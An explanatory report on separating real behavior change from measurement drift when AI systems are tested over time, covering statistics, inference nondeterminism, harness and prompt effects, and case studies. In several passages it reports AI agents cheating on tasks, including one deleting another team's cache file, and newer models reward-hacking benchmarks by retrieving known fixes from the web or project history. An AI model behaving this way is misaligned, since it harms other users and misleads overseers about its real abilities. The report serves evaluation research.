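# Detecting Real Change versus Measurement Drift in Longitudinal AI Monitoring

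## Why a changed score need not mean a changed AI system

Longitudinal monitoring of AI means repeatedly testing an AI system, or its successive versions, and comparing the scores. Developers do this before they ship an update, and outside evaluators do it to find out whether new releases behave better or worse than old ones. A score depends on how the test was run as well as on the model, and evaluators revise their tests while developers revise their models. If a model misbehaves in fewer test runs than its predecessor did, most readers conclude that the developer has made it safer. That may be true, but the difference could also come from a change in the test.

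A current example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. Gray Swan's researchers write benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), run each new model on them and publish the results, so far for 78 models on 17 benchmarks. They keep the test items private to keep them out of training data. One benchmark measures how often AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task) cheat to complete ordinary jobs. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

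According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% (uncertainty interval 1.2% to 7.8%). This is a large improvement if Gray Swan tested both models in the same way. But it is hard to keep a test the same for years, because tests need repair and renewal. The tracker's changelog for December 2, 2026 already lists results on version 2.0 of another benchmark, which measures whether agents obey hostile instructions hidden in the material they read.

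### What goes into a score

The setup is everything an evaluator uses to take the measurement: prompts, questions, test software, hardware, the sampling settings that control how random a model's answers are, and the grader. The harness is the part of the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and records its answers. The grader can be a person, a piece of code or a judge, which is an AI model that grades another system's outputs. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, code gives the same grade every time but fails valid answers that come in an unexpected form, while a judge can handle open-ended work but can grade the same output differently on two occasions. Evaluators also have to calibrate a judge against human graders.

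Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the grader, because cheating is usually harder to identify than a wrong answer. Evaluators usually rely on human inspection or on judges, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that both can be unreliable. It instead plants detectable loopholes in the tasks so that software can spot their use automatically. NIST, the US standards institute, searched old test records for cheating with a transcript-review tool and had people confirm every case it reported. It still warned that its figures show what the current tool detected, "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". A better tool could find more cheating in the same records even though the models had not changed. Prompt wording also affects the results. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), stricter wording alone cut the cheating rate of 22 models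 from 33.0% to 8.5%.

A simple model of a score has three parts:

score = behavior of the system + effect of the setup + random error

"Behavior" here is the rate that the system would show, over very many trials, under some agreed reference setup. The effect of the setup is whatever the actual setup adds to that rate or takes away from it. Random error is the luck of the particular trials. Subtracting an earlier score from a later one gives

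change in score = change in behavior + change in setup effect + change in random error

If the evaluator keeps the setup fixed, and it affects the system equally on both occasions, the setup effect cancels out. Even a crude and biased test can then track change quite well, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy can still show weight loss. If the setup changes, its effect may no longer cancel out. A real change is a change in the system's behavior that the same setup would register. Measurement drift is a change in the score that comes from the setup, whether sudden or gradual.

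Scores alone cannot show whether the AI system's behavior changed or the measurement setup did. If one explanation fits a series of scores, another that adds two points to the behavior on some date and subtracts two points from the setup effect on the same date fits equally well. This is true however many scores the series contains, if the setup may have changed at any point. Running more trials does not help, because it reduces only the random error. Statisticians call it confounding when two causes change together and the data cannot show which of them produced the effect. Separating the causes requires further measurements or an assumption about one of them.

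Suppose an evaluator runs an agent through 1,000 trials and finds misbehavior in 60 of them, or 6%. Some months later, after the test setup has changed, the evaluator runs another 1,000 trials and finds misbehavior in 100 of them, or 10%.

The usual check is whether luck could explain the rise. Pooling both tests gives a rate of 8%, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.08 × 0.92 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or about 0.0121. The rise of 0.04 is about 3.3 standard errors. If the trials are independent and nothing had changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in roughly one in a thousand such comparisons, so luck is a poor explanation.

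Yet the result has several possible explanations. The agent may misbehave four points more often. It may behave exactly as before, while a stricter judge flags runs that the old judge let through. It may even have improved by two points while a new setup added six to the score, in which case rolling back the update would make the agent's behavior worse. Running ten times as many trials would push z above 10 but would not eliminate any of these possibilities. The significance test rules out the third term of the equation, but it does not show how much of the rise comes from each of the first two.

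### The weights or the product

The equation also leaves "the system" undefined. In the narrow sense, a model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. But most people use a product in which the company has added a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request), a setting for how long the model reasons, tools, and software to connect these parts. TAIRC's *Version Drift* argues that evaluators always test such a configuration, whatever model name they report. It sorts the changes that can occur under an unchanged name into changes to the model, its configuration, the data pipeline that feeds it, and the evaluation. How to classify a change then depends on the system under test, meaning the one whose behavior the evaluator wants to track.

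| What changed | If the system under test is the weights | If it is the deployed product |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Real change | Real change |
| System prompt or reasoning setting | Measurement drift | Real change |
| Search index or tools that the product relies on | Measurement drift | Real change |
| A fault in the software that serves the model | Measurement drift | Real change |
| Test questions, scoring code or judge | Measurement drift | Measurement drift |

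Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, provided a clear example in the spring of 2026, when users complained for weeks that it had got worse. On March 4, the company had lowered the default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium" to reduce delays (The Decoder, *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*). On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, according to the postmortem quoted in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026). On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. Combined with other prompt changes, this line reduced code quality, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

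The model weights did not cause any of this, and the programming interface (API) through which developers reach the models directly was unaffected, so a researcher tracking the models through the API would have found no decline. Someone who studied the models by running the same coding tasks through Claude Code could have recorded a decline and wrongly blamed the models. The decline was real for paying customers. Anthropic uses "harness" both for the software that runs a test and for the software that turns a model into an agent. Claude Code is the second kind, and for anyone studying the product, it is part of the system under test.

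Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Its own tests did not initially reproduce the faults. According to InfoQ (2026), this was because staff were using different builds from the public one, the bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

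### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

The question of whether a well-known AI system had really changed first drew wide attention in 2023, when many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of the two models then behind ChatGPT, GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%, and its accuracy at telling whether a number is prime also fell sharply, which led journalists to ask whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

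Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University responded in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published on their site AI as Normal Technology. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which it acquires in a long and expensive first phase of training, from its behavior, which developers adjust often and cheaply afterwards. A model may have a capability but not show it in response to a particular prompt. They argued that both alarming results reflected changed behavior and gave no evidence of lost capability.

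Punctuation explained the programming result. Chen and colleagues had taken 50 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode and submitted the model's unedited answers to the site's automatic checker. The June version had started putting three backticks before and after its code, which make code display neatly in a chat window but stop it from running in a Python file. In a later revision, the researchers stripped out the extra text and ran the check again. The March version's score stayed at 52% and the June version's rose to 70%, which turned the apparent collapse into a gain.

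The prime test was flawed because all 500 numbers in the original set were prime, so a model that answered "prime" to everything would have earned full marks. When AI as Normal Technology tried 500 composite numbers, it found that the March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite. The revised study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites, supports the finding about the June version, which called 98.7% of the numbers composite. The published breakdown implies that this version got about 2% of the primes and nearly 100% of the composites right. Its overall accuracy was 51.1%, about what random guessing would achieve. The same model could therefore score anywhere from about 2% to nearly 100%, depending on the mix of primes and composites in the test.

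The critics' case is weaker for the March version, which scored 84.0% on the mixed set, well above guessing. Part of the disagreement may come from the composite numbers each group used. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5, while Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the March version wrote it out but the June version mostly did not, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that request, the gap between the versions narrowed from 33 points to 9, so most of the measured loss depended on how the model responded to it.

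Formatting could also make a newer version look more improved than it was. On a task that required looking up facts in several steps, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer, but the surrounding software discarded it because it could not parse the format. Other changes were not caused by formatting. For example, the share of opinion survey questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June.

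The setup was the same for both versions, so none of this was measurement drift in the strict sense. The mistake was assuming that a fixed setup affects every system equally. Formatting lowered the June version's score on LeetCode's checker by 60 points but did not lower the March version's, so the setup effect did not cancel. Evaluators still run into this problem. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that seemed much better at a database task. The model had started capping the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

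Whether GPT-4 "got worse" depended on what the user needed from it. A company whose software ran the model's code unedited saw a working product break, and AI as Normal Technology grants that such a user gains little from hearing that the model still has the ability. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving or declining. In lecture slides that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed among the hard problems of evaluation how to tell whether a result reflects something intrinsic to the model or an artifact of the prompt. TAIRC observes of the GPT-4 study that outsiders face a further disadvantage because they can compare outputs but cannot see what the provider changed.

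Biologists faced a similar problem in the early 2000s, when measurements of gene activity differed between laboratories and processing dates for reasons unrelated to the tissue samples. They called these shared differences batch effects and developed statistical corrections for them. The best known correction, ComBat, later spread to brain imaging.

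## How much scores vary when nothing has changed

If an evaluator runs the same test twice on an unchanged AI system, the two scores usually differ. The size of this random error determines the smallest change that monitoring can detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured it with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The questions probed whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task required. Across 40 configurations of two small open models, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although the true difference was zero. The 95% confidence intervals excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, about the number expected by chance, so the intervals were about the right width.

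### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

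Models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

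The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch (unrelated to batch effects), and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Since batch size depends on how busy the server is, other people's traffic can change an answer.

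Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same text through a small model twice alone and once in a group of 32. Repeating the solo run changed nothing, but grouping changed the top-ranked token at 62 of 32,640 steps, all of them among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading candidates were closest. Because each token influences all later ones, even these rare changes affect many answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed at some point between the solo and grouped runs before the researchers applied their remedy, a form of extra training.

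Thinking Machines eliminated the differences by forcing the same order of additions at every group size. All 1,000 answers then matched, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. Greater numerical precision also helps. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and group size. One model's accuracy on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit numbers. These figures mix random variation with hardware differences, which can shift scores systematically.

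Agents magnify small differences between runs, because each action determines what the agent sees next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the resulting variation in scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which automated tests check each fix. The study combined three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperature settings into 12 configurations and ran each ten times, for 60,000 agent runs in total. Within a configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

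Temperature zero did not reduce this spread for any combination of model and harness, and sometimes increased it. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. In one run, it then planned to search for a particular piece of code, searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it planned to check the source code more generally, searched the whole directory and succeeded. Temperature zero can also change the behavior that the evaluator wants to measure. In the simpler harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

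According to Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These run counts give an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. A single run of each agent is therefore weak evidence for many of the small gains that developers announce.

Even 36 runs would not show how much the score depends on which tasks were chosen, because every run uses the same 500 tasks. Another equally suitable set might be easier or harder. If the tasks are a random draw from a larger pool, a single-run score of 31.4% has a standard error of √(0.314 × 0.686/500), or about 2.1 points. DeepSWE-preview's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Variances add, so the choice of tasks accounts for the remaining √(2.1² − 1.0²), or about 1.8 points.

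### The standard error of a change

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two kinds of luck by writing the score on question i as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the average score the model would get over very many attempts at that question, and εᵢ is the luck of one attempt. Call the average variance of that luck σ². For n independently drawn questions with one answer each, the standard error of the mean score is

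SE = √((Var(x) + σ²)/n)

Suppose an evaluator tests a system on two dates with separately drawn questions. The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

SE(separate) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If the evaluator uses the same questions both times, it is better to take the difference on each question, dᵢ = s₂ᵢ − s₁ᵢ, and calculate the standard error from those differences:

SE(paired) = √(Var(d)/n), where Var(d) = Var(s₁) + Var(s₂) − 2Cov(s₁, s₂)

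The covariance is positive when the same questions tend to be hard on both dates, as we would expect for two versions of a model. Pairing scores by question then removes much of the variation in difficulty from the comparison.

In the earlier example, an agent's misbehavior rate rose from 6% to 10%, a rise of 3.3 standard errors if the two tests use different tasks. Now suppose both tests use the same 1,000 tasks, one trial each, and the agent misbehaves on 40 tasks both times, on 20 only the first time and on 60 only the second. The rates are still 6% and 10%, but Var(d) is 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784. The standard error falls to 0.89 percentage points, so the rise is now 4.5 standard errors.

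The gain can be much larger. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a gap must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that once scores are paired, random variation between answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, which is why averaging helps so much. All of this evidence comes from tests of correctness, so it may not carry over to tests of misbehavior.

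With K answers per question, however, the standard error is √((Var(x) + σ²/K)/n), so averaging reduces only the σ²/K term. Ten answers to one question show how reliably the model handles that question, but not whether it can handle another. Suppose a test has 100 questions whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the model answers each ten times. An evaluator who treats these as 1,000 independent answers will calculate a standard error of 1.6 points, when the correct figure is 3.2.

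Closely related questions can also make a score look more precise than it is. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Kaplan asked 30 questions in six wordings each and counted the 180 versions as 30 pieces of evidence.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In a simple true/false example with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, temperature zero turns every success rate into either 0 or 100%. This removes the random variation in each answer but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and the two effects cancel exactly. A single run is no more precise, and averaging repeated answers to the same questions no longer helps.

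These formulas also give the size of change a test could have missed. A change must be about 2.8 standard errors for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power). For Kaplan, that was about 3 points when a model gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points when its answers varied more. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions.

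### Opposing changes beneath a small average gain

A steady average can conceal large changes on individual questions. To find them, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed the Reliable Change Index, which Jacobson and Truax introduced in 1991 to judge whether a psychotherapy patient had changed by more than measurement error could explain. Benchmark questions, or items, take the place of patients:

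RCI = (p₂ − p₁)/S_diff

S_diff = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²), where SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

The values p₁ and p₂ are the old and new versions' shares of correct answers on one item. SD is the standard deviation of those shares across items, and r is their reliability. Cacioli estimated r by repeatedly splitting each item's ten answers in half and checking how well the halves agreed. An index above 1.96 counts as reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 counts as reliable deterioration.

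For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the SEM values were 0.058 and 0.062, so S_diff was √(0.058² + 0.062²) = 0.085. If Llama 3 answered an item correctly 3 times out of 10 and Llama 3.1 answered it correctly 6 times, the index would be 0.3/0.085 = 3.5, which counts as a reliable improvement. A rise from 3 to 4 would give an index of 1.2, which is too small to count as one.

The index overstates the evidence that the first item changed. Treating the answers as ten independent draws from each version gives a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/10 + 0.6 × 0.4/10), or 0.21, so the change is only 1.4 standard errors. The index uses the same S_diff for every item, and that value is low because most items produced no variation. Cacioli acknowledges that the method is an approximation but considers it conservative because separate estimates for different difficulty levels flagged even more changes. The direct calculation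 suggests that the index instead flags changes too readily for items of middling difficulty.

Cacioli compared two pairs of small models on 2,000 multiple-choice items from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge and reasoning. Each model answered every item ten times.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Items reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
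| Items reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Items with no reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| Items excluded as floor or ceiling | 52.4% | 67.4% |

Qwen's gain of 2.8 points was the net result of 306 items improving and 254 worsening. Most of these changes are too large to be noise, even by the stricter calculation, because the median change was 0.9, or nine answers in ten. The Llama result is less certain because its median change was 0.5 and the published counts conflict. The shares in the table give 426 changed items, but a separate breakdown of the items away from floor and ceiling gives 591.

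The losses were also in different subjects, with more items worsening than improving in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen. Someone who chose the new Qwen model for legal questions because its average had risen might have got worse answers. Asking each question once at temperature zero is a poor way to find such changes. For the Llama pair, this method missed 179 of the 425 items that the index classed as changed, and 83 of the 329 changes it reported were not reliable.

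Both versions had either failed every attempt at the excluded items (the floor) or passed every attempt (the ceiling). Ten identical results do not prove that a model's success rate is 0 or 100%. A model that solves an item one time in four will fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time. This matters for safety tests, where many scenarios are at the floor because misbehavior is rare. If an update raised the rate of cheating in some scenario from 1% to 10%, ten new runs would still show no cheating about a third of the time.

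Exclusion also affects the results for the items that remain. If the old version always failed an item, that item stays in the analysis only if the new version got it right at least once, so its score must have risen. This partly explains why, among the remaining items that Llama 3 rarely answered correctly, 163 reliably improved and none reliably worsened.

### Twelve generations of open chat models

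*The Moving Target* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compared changes between model releases with those that chance alone might produce. It covers three successive generations of each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each model answered 200 fixed items from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, bias, toxicity and excessive refusal. Each item was asked with three prompt templates, giving 36,000 scored answers in total.

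The no-change reference is the average gap that chance alone would produce if neighboring generations shared the same underlying rate, estimated by pooling their results. It was 2.22 points. The actual gap between neighboring generations averaged 8.00 points, 3.6 times as large, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. Model size does not explain the result, since the gap still averaged 7.68 points for releases that kept the same number of parameters.

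The reference treats all answers as independent, although three answers to one item under different templates are likely to agree. If the extra templates added no information, the reference would grow by a factor of √3, to about 3.8 points, which is still less than half of the observed gap. The reference also doesn't account for the pairing of items across generations, which would normally make chance differences smaller. The researchers stored only total counts, so nobody can redo the analysis item by item.

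For these reasons, *The Moving Target* presents its comparison as descriptive, not as a significance test. The audit covered only models with at most 12 billion parameters, run in a compressed 4-bit form, and none that are available only through a company's API. Four of the five benchmarks were not in their standard versions. The audit also does not show which changes in training, model size or chat formatting moved the scores. The paper recommends recording the exact model version and test date with each score, and repeating the test for each materially new release.

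## How infrastructure, prompts and test software shift scores

A change in the setup can shift every run's score in the same direction, so repeating the test does not average out the shift. The change may be in the machines, the prompt, the software that reads the answers or the service that runs the model. Measured effects range from about one point to more than 90.

### Memory limits and decaying environments

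A coding agent can score higher when it runs on a better-equipped computer. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out at the command line. Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed in its runs, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

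The cause was how the system enforced resource limits. Each task runs in a container, a separate environment with its own memory and processor time, and Terminal-Bench recommends how much of each to provide. Anthropic's system guaranteed exactly that amount and shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment, whereas the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from the strict limit (1x) to no limit, with the same model, harness and tasks.

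| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to about 3x, the extra resources mainly prevented spurious crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate hardly moved, because most of the agents whose containers crashed would have failed anyway. Above 3x, the tasks became easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Runs that no longer crashed could account for at most 1.6 points of that rise, so more than 2 points must have come from agents using approaches that the tighter limits had ruled out.

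For example, in one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a standard set of data science packages. This works when memory is generous, but under tight limits the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The memory limit therefore affects both the scores and which model looks better.

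Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher ceiling, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. However, a p-value of 0.40 is weak evidence that two settings are equivalent, because a small enough test would show no significant difference between almost any two. Scores still varied by nearly 2 points in the range up to 3x. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

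The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Giving tasks five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure this.

A test environment can also change without anyone editing it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 fixed the software versions inside each container, but agents could still download things from the internet. By the time Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 in May, changes in outside software had affected nine tasks. The new version repaired 28 tasks, including eight that had too few resources for at least one valid approach. Most of the agents tested improved, and Claude Code running Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. Anyone who compared Opus 4.6's score on version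 2.0 with its successor's score on version 2.1 would have mistaken part of the gain from the repairs for an improvement in the model.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found similar decay in several other benchmarks, whose published reference solutions no longer passed the benchmarks' own tests. This suggests a simple check, running the reference solutions before each round of testing. No AI model is involved, so if a solution that used to pass now fails, the likely cause is the setup. The check misses some faults, such as grading software that an agent can tamper with, because the reference solutions will still pass.

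### Prompt formatting, answer length and extraction

Evaluators often begin a prompt with a few solved examples to show the model the kind of answer they want. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character separating these examples, trying 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| Model | Best score | Worst score | Average over 30 characters |
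|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing parenthesis) | 73.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 49.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 69.3% |

Su and colleagues could make any of the models they ranked come first by choosing the separator character. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen's average from 49.7% to 63.9%.

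The gap between best and worst exaggerates the usual effect. GPT-4o's result with a question mark was an outlier compared with its average, and few evaluators would choose that separator. On ARC-Challenge, another test, the four open models had gaps of only 1.8 to 10.5 points. But ordinary separators can also have large effects. On a task of classifying bank customers' questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score ranged from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. A routine update to a prompt template could easily swap one for the other.

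Newer models may be less sensitive to changes in prompt and temperature. The research group Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with the reasoning model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of the same setup varied about as much. With so few questions, the test could have missed a real effect of a few points.

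Formatting often lowers a score because the software cannot read the answer, as in the dispute over GPT-4's code. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) varied the text around each question and recorded the share of correct answers and the share that the software could read. Phi-4's accuracy differed by 76 points between the best and worst wording, averaged over seven tasks, and its readable share differed by 97. For Mistral 7B, the differences were 22 and 28 points. Because the software marked unreadable answers as wrong, an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have mistaken a reading failure for a lack of ability.

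Limits on the length of answers can have an even larger effect. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B the GSM8K mathematics problems with different caps on the number of tokens per answer. With a cap of 8 tokens it scored 0.08%, because it almost never reached an answer, and with 1,024 it scored 93.18%. With a cap of 256, which might seem reasonable for school mathematics, it scored 51.55%, and the cap cut off 59.2% of its answers.

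In a separate run with the model's reasoning mode turned on, the same cap of 256 tokens cut off every answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. Newer models may reason for longer than the ones they replace, so a cap that suited the old version could make the new one look worse on an unchanged test. Verma recommends reporting the share of answers that hit the cap and raising the cap until that share is close to zero.

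After the model finishes, a program has to find the answer in its text. Verma saved one set of answers and scored it with three different rules for finding the final number. The results ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%, although the text was identical. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistics puzzles, shows that a better rule does not help every model equally. Cleaning up the answers before scoring raised GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0 and Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1, but did nothing for runs that were already in the right format. (Replacing an AI judge raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

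### The harness and access to the answers

For agents, the harness also controls how much of its earlier work the model can see and when it must stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of how much the harness affects scores. On SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart when they all used the standard harness.

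Zhang and colleagues conclude that, on long tasks, scores often vary more with the harness than with the choice among leading models. They compare how much one model's scores differ between two very different harnesses with how much scores differ among six models of similar strength. The scores come from public leaderboards, so other settings may have differed too. Still, the comparison shows that a new harness can produce as large a jump in scores as a new model would. When the evaluation group METR changed its harness, it needed results from the same models under both harnesses, as a later section describes.

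Harnesses can also change safety scores. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models with and without three harnesses, on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two harnesses lowered the pooled safety score by less than a point. The third, which divided each question among several model calls and combined their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

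That average combines large changes in both directions. On the sycophancy questions, the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Correcting for the harness by adding back the pooled loss of 7.3 points would leave Opus's score 9.5 points too low and Llama's 26.1 points too high.

Gringras traced much of the problem to a formatting change inside the harness. When the harness split up a multiple-choice question, it left the answer options out of most of the calls, so the models were answering open questions instead. In a separate experiment without a harness, the same sycophancy items gave safety scores 19.6 points higher as open questions than as multiple-choice ones. Part of that gap may come from the grading, because a judge graded the open answers and ordinary software graded the multiple-choice ones.

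The harness also determines what an agent can look up. Many coding benchmarks consist of real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the solution is often on the web or in the project's saved history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, tested the effect in 2026. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro problems and classed 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the known fix. Most of the copying came from the web, though in 9% of attempts the agent searched the project's history for the later change that fixed the bug.

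Cursor then built a sealed version of the test that replaced each project's history with a single starting entry and blocked the internet, apart from approved sites for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a percentage point. If sealing affected only the attempts that had copied a fix, Opus 4.8 could have solved about three-quarters of the bugs in those attempts without copying.

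The sealed test also changes the apparent rate of progress. These are the results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, with both models at their highest reasoning setting.

| | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Gain | 14.8 points | 6.0 points |

About 60% of the gain disappeared. As with GPT-4 in 2023, the same setup affected the two versions differently, because the newer model had become much more likely to exploit a leak that had been there all along. Its behavior had really changed, but an evaluator tracking coding ability would have mistaken the change for greater skill. Sealing the test partway through a series of measurements would create the opposite problem, a sudden drop in scores with no change in the models.

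### Faults in the service that runs the model

The same model weights can score differently depending on the inference engine, the software that runs them. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that some engines add a hidden marker to the start of the prompt, and that removing it improved GSM8K scores by up to 8.34 points. By default, the engine Ollama discourages a model from repeating itself. Turning this off raised one small reasoning model's score by 11.67 points. Verma cites a study by Pape and colleagues in which changing only the engine shifted the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) by 8.9 points.

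Most outside evaluators use a model through a company's API and cannot see these settings. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different providers, some providers cut answers short or rejected requests because of heavy traffic. In one case, the evaluator's choice of reasoning effort never reached the model, so low, medium and high effort performed alike.

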